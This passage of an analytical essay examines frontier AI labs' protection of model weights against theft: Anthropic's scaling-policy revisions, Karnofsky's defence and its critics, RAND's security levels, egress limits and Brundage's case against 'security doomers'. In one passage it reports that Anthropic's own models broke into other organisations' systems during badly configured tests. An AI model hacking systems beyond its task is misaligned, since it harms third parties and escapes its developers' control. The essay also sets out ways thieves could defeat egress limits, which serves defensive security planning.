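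Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, objected on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic had weakened its security standard just before it had to meet it. The company counted employees with access to systems that process model weights as sophisticated insiders, and Greenblatt thought this might include a large share of the technical staff. He also doubted that Anthropic could keep out criminal gangs without meeting the original standard, since hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account.

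His objection depends on how many people have that access. Suppose each account that can reach the weights has a one in 1,000 chance per year of being hacked and used to steal them. The risk of theft is then about 3 per cent a year with 30 such accounts and about 26 per cent with 300.

According to Greenblatt's summary, Anthropic made the change because it thought the dangers that triggered ASL-3 did not depend much on theft. A novice who wants help with a weapon is unlikely to have stolen a model, and Anthropic did not think theft was the main danger from a model that could do a junior AI researcher's job. Greenblatt replied that others might steal a valuable model for their own reasons and let it spread. He also pointed out that ASL-3 security had to be good enough for every model up to the much higher ASL-4 thresholds, including models that could greatly speed up AI research.

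Anthropic's reason, like DeepMind's reasons for its lower targets, is about how much harm a theft would do, so it isn't fatalistic even if it is wrong. Karnofsky's account of the same period comes closer to fatalism. He says some people at Anthropic thought ASL-3 was supposed to prevent theft even by skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time the company had. Others thought it set an easier standard, which he believes the company would probably have met even without its most ambitious new control, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. He doesn't give this confusion as the reason for the footnote.

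### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0 separates the measures the company plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take to keep the risks low. Protection against state attackers moved to the second group.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, it had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but found a wide "zone of ambiguity" in which it could not show whether the risk was low or high. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible without collective action. As an example, Anthropic cited RAND's judgment that SL5 is "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the purpose of the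 policy.

Anthropic has replaced the old promises with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets dated goals. The company calls these goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and grades itself on them. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, estimate the danger from Anthropic's models and describe any gap between its safeguards and those it recommends for the industry.

### Karnofsky's defence

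Karnofsky (2026) gives the fullest defence of the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post he wrote on his own behalf, not Anthropic's. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the rewrite the next month.

Karnofsky starts from a forecast by Anthropic's leaders, who saw a reasonable probability that the company's models would cross the two higher thresholds within about two years. He sees no plausible way to protect weights and safeguards from state-backed programmes by then, except by pausing AI development, potentially for years, or by prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be similar. If the best-resourced states made the weights a top target, he argues, the necessary measures would be incompatible with developing AI quickly.

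So the promise would soon have required a pause, and he thinks a pause by Anthropic alone would do little good. Some companies close behind would treat it as a chance to overtake. He also doesn't expect it to alarm governments into acting, because Anthropic couldn't yet prove that its models were dangerous and would look deluded. He adds that the leader in a race is more credible than a straggler when it proposes a draw. He accepts that a pause might be right in some future circumstances, but he doesn't think he can define them well enough to promise one.

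He also argues that the promise was doing harm before the company had to keep it. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the thresholds would have been "extremely damaging to the company", so he felt that staff were under enormous pressure to find that models fell short of the threshold or that protections were on track. He doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable judgment, but he wanted the pressure gone. A Risk Report should be easier to write honestly if a bad result doesn't automatically stop the company's work.

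Karnofsky's last argument is about which kind of security matters. The ASL-3 standard led Anthropic to hire more security staff, concentrate on protecting weights and put a lot of work into limiting outgoing data. He approves of the hiring and thinks the data limits were a reasonable bet. But he worries that the focus on weights made the company underinvest in the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that help against every kind of attack. An attacker might want to sabotage training or steal customer data without copying a model. Karnofsky takes some of the blame because he had urged companies to concentrate on weights.

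### Goals that people can reach

Karnofsky believes the new goals will make Anthropic work harder, even though the consequences for missing them are less severe. He compares Anthropic to a runner, who he says will finish a 5K faster when trying for a personal best than for the world record.

Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 persuaded Karnofsky of this. The policy required its models to resist jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, about chemical and biological weapons. Many departments had to cooperate, and Karnofsky thinks they did so because everyone knew the goal was public and had the leadership's support. The work on ASL-4 had no such urgency. Its goals were so daunting that staff could only try approaches that were unlikely to work, or improve security bit by bit, and hope the deadline would not come soon.

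The difference between level and slope also applies to the chance of meeting a goal. Suppose missing a public goal would cost a company $100 million in lost reputation, and an all-out effort costs $20 million more than an ordinary one. If the extra effort raises the chance of success from 20 to 70 per cent, it is worth $50 million and the company should make it. If the goal is state-proof security and the extra effort raises the chance from zero to 1 per cent, it is worth only $1 million. A company that believes the gain would be this small will make the ordinary effort, even if it would much prefer to succeed.

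But under the old policy, Anthropic risked a forced pause as well as embarrassment. If a pause would cost $10 billion, raising the chance of avoiding it by one percentage point would be worth $100 million, five times the cost of the extra effort. On these numbers, the old promise should have pushed people to work hard. Perhaps it didn't because they never expected Anthropic to pause. Karnofsky himself doubts that any frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. People have little reason to prepare to meet a promise if they expect the company to revise it first, and their failure to prepare makes revision more likely.

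A company can also make a distant goal motivating by rewarding progress towards it. If Anthropic's reputation suffered in proportion to how far it fell short of state-proof security, extra effort would reduce the damage even though the company was sure to miss the target. Karnofsky answers that staff can't follow two incompatible plans, one based on what they can achieve and the other on what would make the risk very low.

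His evidence is one company's experience, and he isn't sure that the jailbreak work was worth the attention it received. Anthropic has since met a goal from its first Roadmap, which gives him some support. In February 2026 it set out to build, by January 2027, an internal method that found more serious jailbreaks than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding flaws. It finished in October. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that, on eight test questions and three generations of safeguards, the automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. Anthropic ran that comparison itself, and finishing three months early could also mean that the goal wasn't very ambitious.

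### The critics' case

One commenter under Karnofsky's post, who has an amateur background in computer security, agrees with his forecast. The commenter had been saying for years that Anthropic could not protect itself from state hackers and would change the ASL-4 standard before it had to meet it. Anthropic employees dismissed this, saying that the company was aiming for that level of protection and was ready to pause if it fell short. Some advised the commenter to defer to Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's head of security. More than a dozen times, employees compared the policy to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

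The commenter therefore regards version 3.0 as a broken promise, despite the clause that allowed revisions. The commenter also sees it as a sign that Anthropic judges its own abilities badly. If the company was so wrong about computer security, where attackers have had the advantage for decades, its confidence about harder problems deserves less trust.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objects to what replaced the promise. He concludes that Anthropic now has almost no meaningful commitments about when to release a model. The company promises to make a good argument that the risk is acceptable, but "they decide what is a good argument". He finds the Roadmap's public goals reasonable enough in principle, but they aren't commitments either.

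The critics could add that the old policy already covered the case in which protection proved impossible, because it required Anthropic not to build the model. Suppose a city says that a new bridge will stay closed until it can carry 40 tonnes, and its engineers then report that they can't manage this before summer. Their report is a reason to keep the bridge closed, and it would be strange to drop the 40-tonne rule because of it, since the rule exists for bridges that can't carry the load.

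Karnofsky would say that a pause by Anthropic alone would protect nobody, because rivals with equally weak security are already doing the same work. His defence therefore depends on what rivals do, as much as Google DeepMind's clause does. He says a slowdown might be a good idea even for Anthropic if every other developer had stopped. The forecast that states can steal the weights explains why the promise would have led to a pause, but the decision to drop the promise depends on a separate claim that a pause by one company is useless or harmful.

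Karnofsky thinks a long enough pause could make the weights secure, so his position isn't fatalism. He expects the risk from the most capable attackers to stay high until the security effort becomes enormous, and he thinks the money and delay would do more good elsewhere.

Karnofsky's argument is weaker for states' routine operations, which RAND's SL4 covers. Anthropic's quotation from RAND concerns only SL5, and Karnofsky's remark about extreme measures concerns top-priority attacks by the best-resourced states. A security expert cited by Harris and Harris thought SL4 would take at least a year and a half to two years, about as long as Karnofsky thought Anthropic had. The old policy didn't specify which of the two kinds of attack it covered, so the company could have promised to stop the routine ones by 2028 and left the rest to the industry. That goal would have been ambitious and perhaps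 achievable, as Karnofsky thinks goals should be.

Anthropic also had a lot to gain from the forecast. If its leaders had judged state-level protection feasible, they would have had to pay for it, and if they had judged it infeasible but kept the promise, they would have had to stop work. Outsiders can't check their judgment. Karnofsky describes how the policy tempted staff to underrate their models' abilities, and the same incentive could tempt them to underrate what security can achieve.

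This suspicion is a weak reason to doubt the forecast about SL5, because RAND and the hostile commenter share that forecast and gain nothing from it. It is a stronger reason to doubt the claim that a pause would be useless, since a company that profits from continuing is badly placed to judge that, and few outsiders know enough about its rivals to check. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed things that made him ask what Anthropic really is, including version 3.0 and deals for $500 billion of computing power. Mowshowitz quotes the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

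### What Anthropic did next

If the forecast were only an excuse, Anthropic should have eased off on security once the promise was gone. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* makes it possible to check, at least roughly. These are the goals that bear most on theft and tampering, with their state on 19 October 2026:

| Goal | Target date | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
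| Moonshot: a small prototype of research under extreme security | 15 May, later 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved", but with little work on physical security |
| Moonshot: a way to check that outputs come from a particular set of weights | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Central records of all critical AI development, searched by AI for spies and intruders | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| "Leveling up across the board", a long list of small improvements | 1 July 2027 | Not yet due; data-centre and platform security added |

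Anthropic started the moonshots because it might one day face the world's best-resourced attackers, so it had not given up on defending against the strongest states when it dropped the promise. The project on checking outputs guards against someone secretly altering a model but would not stop a thief from copying it. The prototype of a secure research environment, which is directly relevant to theft, was meant to show how much working on networks cut off from the outside world would slow Anthropic down.

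In May, Anthropic moved the prototype's first deadline back by four and a half months so that staff could work on the smaller improvements instead. It also said that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within the next one or two years. Anthropic continued the project when a fatalist would have cancelled it, partly to get a "more confident and grounded view", and by October it had run real workloads in prototype environments. It then said that it planned to deploy systems soon for running models in isolated environments, and that it had begun putting other controls from the project into production.

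Anthropic avoided self-confirming fatalism by testing a defence it doubted. But running models in isolation is easier than isolating a whole research company, so the October plan doesn't show that the doubt in May was wrong. Anthropic also judged its own progress generously, counting the goal as broadly achieved although it had done little on physical security. Its public update omits figures for costs, timelines and lost productivity that would have helped outsiders judge Karnofsky's claim that strong security is incompatible with fast work.

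By the end of May, no later change to the policy had restored the promise. Version 3.1 made it clearer that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, ask for outside reviews of Risk Reports. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. In the Roadmap, Anthropic aims to keep the weights "highly protected against most attackers" but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness".

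On 31 August Anthropic announced a larger security effort. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, the company would block outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, check identities more strictly on internal services and cut the number of human and automated accounts that can reach model weights or customer data. Cutting the number of accounts far enough would answer part of Greenblatt's objection. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security.

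Anthropic took these measures because its own models had broken into other organisations' systems during badly configured tests. Like OpenAI's measures after the attack on Hugging Face, they show how much a company can do quickly after an embarrassment, but they are weaker evidence of how it responds to the threat of spies.

### A delay to protect the weights

The clearest evidence against the excuse theory is that Anthropic put off training a new base model for more than a month to better protect its weights and other secrets from theft. The company disclosed this in its October filing for a stock market listing and warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

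On 30 November, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that training would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and the model's alignment with human values. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic had built highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models, had fixed more than 18,000 internal security flaws, and was moving over 100 more employees to safety and security. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that he might extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

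Anthropic slowed down for security nine months after dropping a commitment to do so, apparently without waiting for its rivals. Karnofsky had said only that companies would not slow down significantly because of policies like the old one, and no rule required this delay. He was also thinking of a pause that might last years. But Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. If Anthropic can delay that long, competition leaves it more room for security than Karnofsky's post suggests. The 18,000 flaws support Karnofsky's other argument, that the company had neglected ordinary security, though Amodei said AI tools were finding flaws on a similar scale across the industry.

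Sceptics doubt that the delay hurt Anthropic much. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software engineer's blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. The engineer believes there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But the company kept releasing products that autumn, and its shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy them that day. The post's main complaint, which resembles Mowshowitz's, is that Anthropic both sets the conditions for ending the pause and judges whether they have been met.

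In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay, Amodei writes that the risk from building AI depends on what developers and governments do, and is not a fixed chance of disaster like a roll of the dice. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not reach powerful AI first. A chief executive with these views has good reason to keep improving security, but is unlikely to accept a rule that could halt his company for years.

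The change may matter soon. Anthropic thinks it plausible that its systems could fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as early as the start of 2027, several months before the July target for its long list of security improvements. Under the old policy, a model that crossed the threshold for dramatically faster AI progress would have required state-level protection or a halt. Version 3.0 allows Anthropic to continue without either. If it judges the risk high, it must explain in a Risk Report how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

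## RAND's assessment and the case against "security doomers"

When Anthropic dropped its promise to resist theft by states, it cited RAND's judgment that SL5, the strongest level of protection, is "currently not possible". But RAND wanted companies to start soon because that protection didn't exist in 2024 and might take five years to build. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, made a similar argument in 2025 against people he calls "security doomers". Both he and RAND accept that a determined state could probably steal a leading model's weights, but they think companies should still work hard to prevent it.

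### How RAND made its estimates

RAND (2024) based its report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, mainly on interviews with 32 experts. Eighteen worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. Six had national security jobs in government, six came from the wider security industry, and two specialised in insider threats.

The researchers compiled 38 methods of theft, from cracking passwords to bribing staff and breaking into buildings, and found real attacks that used most of them. The experts then estimated how likely each type of attacker would be to succeed with each method, on a scale from 1 (up to a 20 per cent chance) to 5 (more than 80 per cent). Getting a spy hired, for instance, scores 1 for criminal groups, 3 for a leading state's routine operations and 5 for its top-priority ones. Bribery scores 4 even for criminal groups.

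RAND asked the experts to imagine an average technology company with only SL1 security. The high scores that a fatalist could quote therefore show the risk where protection is weakest, and don't measure how that risk changes as security improves. An attack also counted as a success if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if several steps remained.

RAND's evidence about the slope is its set of benchmarks, which list the minimum measures a system would probably need at each security level. The benchmarks are informed opinion about what would stop an attacker, which the team compiled by consulting the experts repeatedly. Nobody could test the highest benchmark because no system at that level existed.

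The true risk may also be higher than the scores. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public, so an estimate based on publicly known attacks would be too low. RAND also counted at least one case, and arguably two, of an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

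### What "currently not possible" means

RAND's finding describes the technology of 2024. RAND thought off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not yet defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Several measures in its SL5 benchmark still needed developing, though RAND says it avoided any that required novel research or might prove infeasible. One measure, special hardware that could run a model without ever releasing its weights, comes close to breaking that rule, because RAND knew of no existing version and listed many unanswered questions about how to build one.

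Even a finished SL5 system would not guarantee that the weights are safe. RAND writes that an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most of the operations it is meant to stop, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. To reach SL5, a company would need armed guards, a completely isolated network for most work with the weights, and a rule that nobody touches the system alone. It would also need eight independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. SL4 requires four layers and SL3 requires two.

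Suppose an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of getting through each layer. Two layers cut the chance of a complete break-in to 25 per cent, four to 6 per cent and eight to 0.4 per cent. But if there is also a 10 per cent chance that one flaw opens every layer, the risk with eight layers is just over 10 per cent, and a ninth would hardly help. RAND therefore wants testers to attack each layer separately, and to treat any layer's failure as a failure of the whole system.

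### What the experts disagreed about

The experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed much more about how well anyone could defend against leading states. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever significantly hinder a top-priority state operation. The second view is fatalism about that kind of attacker. RAND doesn't report how many experts held it.

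The experts also disagreed about particular measures. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls sharply, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. They debated limits on outgoing data heatedly. Some called the limits incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others said they were ineffective and would harm that work. The most controversial measures were generally those that would most reduce productivity and collaboration.

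A developer that can't tell which experts are right should not act as if the fatalists are. Suppose it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the fatalists are right and a 20 per cent chance that the $300 million programme from the earlier examples would cut the risk of theft by 30 percentage points. The expected reduction is 6 points, which is worth $600 million if a theft would cost $10 billion. The developer should buy the programme unless it is more than 90 per cent sure that the fatalists are right, and RAND's interviews give no basis for being that sure.

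### What RAND recommended

RAND listed eight urgent priorities and thought companies could carry out most of them within about a year. It told them to:

- write a security plan focused on theft of the weights
- gather all copies onto a few monitored systems
- cut the number of people with access
- make the software that people use to reach the weights harder to copy from
- set up a programme against insider threats
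- build several layers of defence
- hire skilled outsiders to attack the system as a real thief would
- adopt confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area where it does its calculations.

The last is the hardest. The experts overwhelmingly supported it, but the technology was not ready for everyday use in 2024.

None of the eight would make a company fully secure against a state, but most would help against criminals and dishonest employees. RAND said frontier companies had not yet fully adopted them.

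RAND also proposed defenses against the most capable states that would take longer to build, including physical limits on how fast data can leave, isolated networks for training and research, and special hardware for running models. It thought this might take five years and doubted that companies would do it without prompting. It did not specify which models deserve the effort, since that depends on how dangerous they are and whether thieves could get similar abilities elsewhere.

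### What others have built since

In March 2025 a group of security specialists founded the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project hosted by the Institute for Security and Technology. In her talk *Security* that May, its co-leader Lisa Thiergart (2025) gave her own rough estimate that most of the companies had about finished SL2 and were working towards SL3, while a few might have begun on SL4 and some were well behind.

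By 2028 or 2029, the task force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. This is close to the early preparation that Stein-Perlman asked for. A company can also pay for this preparation without committing to the much larger cost of working under SL5.

The first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) concentrates on security measures that take years, such as new buildings and chips. Its acknowledged contributors include OpenAI's chief security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though they did not necessarily endorse the result.

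In their design, the weights stay inside small sealed zones called weight enclaves. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only code that the company has tested and signed. Its connection to the rest of the company has a physical speed limit, which should prevent a thief from moving the weights out even if other defences fail. Anyone who needs to send more data than the connection allows has to carry it on an encrypted storage device. A wider network with no internet connection surrounds the enclaves, and researchers use it for work that doesn't need direct access to the weights.

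Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor for some of their protection, and that the makers of commercial AI chips don't design them to resist physical attacks. They also say it is unclear whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand attacks by a leading state. If the links can't, training one model across several data centres may become impractical.

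The project's team is now building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers, according to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. But 2028 may be too late for some models. Thiergart and colleagues mainly want SL5 for a company close to automating AI research, a stage that Anthropic thinks it could plausibly reach by early 2027. Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that the effort was probably three years late, but that "it's not over yet" and companies could at least make an attack much more expensive.

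The American government has done less, although RAND thought SL5 would probably need help from the national security community. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by RAND's lead author, Sella Nevo, proposes a national effort to reach it. A more modest proposal, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, would direct the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook" against theft. Darin LaHood, a Republican, introduced it in the House in June 2025. Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced a Senate version that November, FedScoop reported.

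In May 2026, PolicyRisk's tracking page, *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, still listed the House bill as introduced. According to the page's summary, the bill would have the NSA map the weaknesses of advanced data centres and models, consult developers and publish an unclassified set of best practices. Such advice would be more useful to a developer that misjudges how much protection extra security provides than to one that doesn't want to pay for it.

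### The doomer's case

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage half-jokingly uses "security doomers" to mean people who think that no one can protect AI systems from sophisticated state attackers, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He calls this a reasonable perspective. Only the first belief is fatalism, because the second, like Will DePue's, is an objection to the delay.

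An attacker can choose among many ways in and needs to succeed only once, so the defender has to guard them all. States can also spend heavily on an attack. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, reportedly cost about $1 billion and succeeded even though Iran had taken serious steps to protect the site. Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from the US government's personnel office. AI companies are harder to protect than many other targets because their software and hardware come from many suppliers and change constantly.

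The main drawback of strong security is that it slows people down. If fewer employees can access the weights, fewer can help improve the model, and researchers who can't share ideas are less likely to spot one another's mistakes. Brundage wrote that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. A company whose security halved its speed would soon fall behind, and might lose its researchers to a nearby rival. Yet if its security was weak and a spy stole the weights, the public might never find out, and the company might face no consequences.

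Some traditional methods don't suit these companies. Requiring everyone to have a government security clearance would exclude many of the foreign researchers American AI companies depend on. Brundage concedes that extreme measures could destroy the lead they were meant to protect. Thiergart agrees that clearances are too slow, that companies can't replace their foreign staff and that few engineers would move to a data centre in the desert. But she treats these as limits that a new security system has to work within.

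The delays that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted in 2026 slightly weaken the argument from competition, though neither delay slowed a company nearly as much as running at half speed for years would.

### Protecting only the weights

Brundage replies by choosing an easier goal, which is to apply very strict security only to the most important models, and mainly to their weights. He expects that protecting most algorithmic secrets would cost too much because they are easy to memorize and pass on. So he is nearly fatalistic about these secrets but hopeful about weights.

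Brundage expects that some weights will always be worth protecting, because they cost billions of dollars, contain sensitive information or are used for sensitive work. A doomer could object that weights aren't worth much if a rival can copy the model by distillation. Brundage says it isn't clear that DeepSeek did this with OpenAI's o1, and that even if it did, its copy fell short of OpenAI's best models on several tests.

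Almost nobody needs direct access to the weights. Customers never get it, and most researchers at the company can work by sending the model text and reading its replies. RAND agrees that most uses don't require reading the full weights, but warns that many existing tools, including popular ones for debugging models and studying how they work, provide that access. A company would have to replace or restrict these tools before it could remove access without stopping people's work.

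RAND's SL3 benchmark is one example of a restricted system. Up to 100 people could run their own code on the weights, with a limit on how much data they could take out. Up to 50 could work freely with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 could make copies.

### How an egress limit works

Brundage's other hope is that the files are large. An egress limit caps how much data can leave the systems that hold them. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up two trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes. A connection of one gigabit per second could carry that out of the building in about four and a half hours. If the company lets only 10 gigabytes leave each day, the same theft takes

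2,000 gigabytes ÷ 10 gigabytes per day = 200 days.

The thief would also have to use the entire allowance every day, leaving nothing for anyone else, so the company should notice. If he took only 5 per cent of it to stay hidden, he would need 4,000 days, or about 11 years, and by then the model would be worthless to him.

A daily allowance of 10 gigabytes is generous for most research, since it would hold five million pages of plain text at about 2 kilobytes each. The same allowance is far too small for a popular public service. Sending 10 kilobytes of text a day to each of 100 million customers would take a terabyte, half the size of the model. An egress limit therefore works best for a model that only the company's own staff use. Banerjee thought an unreleased model of this kind would be especially valuable to a thief.

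For a public service, Brundage suggests checking the type of data as well as the amount. Software and hardware at each end of a cable could let through approved kinds of requests and answers, up to a daily limit, and hold everything else for review. RAND's special hardware would do something similar by running the model and releasing only its answers.

### What can defeat the limit

A thief doesn't need a perfect copy. Developers can store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which makes the file a quarter of the size and often reduces the model's ability only slightly. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief would do this. Many large models also consist of partly separate sections, only some of which process any given word, and RAND warns that even a quarter of such a model might have dangerous abilities. The table applies several limits to the 2-terabyte model, and its last three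 rows use limits that RAND gives as examples.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full copy (2,000 GB) | Four-bit copy (500 GB) | A quarter of the four-bit copy (125 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GB a day | 200 days | 50 days | 12.5 days |
| 1% of the weights a year (SL3, for some kinds of access) | 100 years | 25 years | 6 years |
| 5% of the weights a year (SL4, all connections) | 20 years | 5 years | 15 months |
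| 50 GB a month (SL5, isolated network) | 40 months | 10 months | 2.5 months |

So the 200 days can shrink to less than two weeks. RAND suggests that companies set their limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller. For a model of this size, RAND's SL5 limit looks loose compared with its SL4 limit, but SL5 requires several people to review and approve anything that leaves the isolated network.

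An egress limit also covers only the routes where the company has installed it. It fails if someone keeps another copy on an unprotected machine, carries the weights out on a storage device or persuades an employee with the right permissions to lift the limit. A physical limit is harder to switch off than a software setting, which is why RAND and the task force both want one. A spy also may not need to copy the weights if he can secretly run the model on the company's own computers, use it for research and take out only the results.

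The limit will become less useful if small models become dangerous. A model with ten billion weights takes up only 5 gigabytes in four-bit form, so a thief could copy it in half a day under the 10-gigabyte daily limit. RAND says the approach may then become untenable. Developers can currently expect their most capable models to be large, but that may not last.

### Nuclear weapons and root keys

Brundage points out that people have guarded some extremely valuable things for decades. No one has detonated a stolen nuclear weapon in San Francisco or New York, although some people would like to. Governments have spent billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of person-years keeping these weapons secure while also keeping them ready for use at short notice.

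But a nuclear weapon goes missing when it is stolen, whereas a thief can copy weights and leave the original in place. Nuclear weapon designs are a closer comparison, and their history is much less encouraging. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American bomb project, passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed that design. Brundage could reply that Fuchs stole something more like an algorithmic secret, because a design is easier to carry than a terabyte of data.

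Brundage's other example is the root key of a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the identity of websites. Anyone who had this secret number could make a fake bank website look genuine to browsers. Authorities keep their root keys in tamper-resistant devices that use the keys to sign documents but never release them. Brundage says authorities routinely protect keys whose theft and misuse would cost billions. RAND makes the same comparison, and considers specialised hardware of this kind far more robust than the other protections it describes.

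A root key is a better analogy than a bomb because, like model weights, it is information that its owner needs to use. But a root key is only a few hundred bytes long, and its owner uses it rarely, for one simple calculation. A leading model runs on many chips at once, and a company may need many copies to serve its customers. The weights also change constantly during training. The small device that protects a root key can't support these uses, and Brundage himself says that the confidential computing available in 2025 couldn't handle the largest models.

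Organisations sometimes fail to guard keys too. RAND cites a 2023 case in which Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key, though not a certificate authority's root key, to read email at US government departments. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its systems to issue hundreds of false certificates, apparently without removing the keys. This is like secretly running a model on its owner's computers. RAND notes that its special hardware would not prevent the misuse of legitimate access either.

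The two analogies refute the strongest form of fatalism, that nobody can keep anything valuable from a determined state, but they don't show that a company can protect a file this large while thousands of chips are using it. Brundage asks for pilot projects and well-funded attempts to break in, which would be better evidence than either analogy.

### Sharing the cost

The doomer assumes that each company pays for its own security. Brundage thinks governments and charities should help, because a defence that one company develops can protect others. He suggests public research money and tax credits to speed up work on confidential computing. He also suggests free, well-documented software that lets employees use a model without being able to copy it, and urges companies to publish what they learn.

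Suppose $200 million of the $300 million programme is one-time design work, and the government pays for it. Each company then pays $100 million. In the earlier example with two equally good models, a company that bought the programme alone reduced its expected loss by $150 million. That was less than the full price, so each company waited for the other. At $100 million, each should buy the programme whatever the other does.

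The savings may be smaller in practice, since every company has its own mixture of chips and software. A subsidy also can't make up for slower research. The draft SL5 standard is an early example of shared design work. Anthropic's prototype of research under extreme security could have been another if the company had published what it cost.

### A dispute about "state-proof" security

Brundage wants to make stealing weights cost much more than recreating them, but doesn't say how often a defence should succeed. Two commenters on the forum LessWrong discussed a more exact standard. One wrote that a company would need state-proof security once AI made its research ten times faster. The other, who had worked in formal security, replied that no such thing exists. The first explained that by "state-proof" they meant an 80 to 90 per cent chance that even a top-priority Chinese effort would fail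 to steal the weights within two years. They said this corresponded roughly to SL5.

The objection that no security is perfect does not apply to this definition, which allows for a good deal of failure. A company with an 80 per cent chance of keeping its weights safe in each two-year period has about a 51 per cent chance of keeping them safe for six years. If five companies had equally good models and each had an 85 per cent chance of keeping its weights safe for two years, the chance that none of the five would lose its weights in that time would be 44 per cent.

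Imperfect security could still discourage a thief. RAND's top category of attack includes operations that cost up to $1 billion. If each attempt cost $1 billion and had a 20 per cent chance of success, a state that kept trying would spend an average of $5 billion per successful theft. That would meet Brundage's standard for a model that cost $2 billion to train, provided the state could get the chips and expertise to train its own.

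The sceptic still didn't believe that anyone could protect a file in regular use this well, and thought RAND's measures didn't cover several standard espionage techniques. That is a serious objection to the 80 to 90 per cent target. But, as with the $300 million programme, security that falls far short of the target can still prevent many thefts, so giving up isn't justified even if the sceptic is right about the target.

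The sceptic also objected that companies would never adopt the necessary measures, especially isolated networks. In the sceptic's experience, clients who asked for high security refused the only method that would provide it, then adopted a much weaker one and called it equivalent. The sceptic therefore thought it futile to try to persuade AI companies, and leaned towards preparing for the consequences of a theft. The sceptic admitted that this would also be hard, because companies would first have to accept that their defences would probably fail.

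This is fatalism about the companies, and it could become self-fulfilling if security experts stopped asking for strong measures because they expected companies to refuse. The evidence so far is mixed. Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic have contributed to a draft standard that requires isolated networks, and Anthropic has run real work in isolated prototypes. But Anthropic also declared its prototype goal "broadly achieved" after doing little on physical security, which is the kind of substitution the sceptic described. The draft standard may allow a similar substitution. It lets the isolated network reach offices in places such as San Francisco through encrypted links, although its authors don't yet know whether such links can keep out a leading state.

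## A developer that expects theft and still invests

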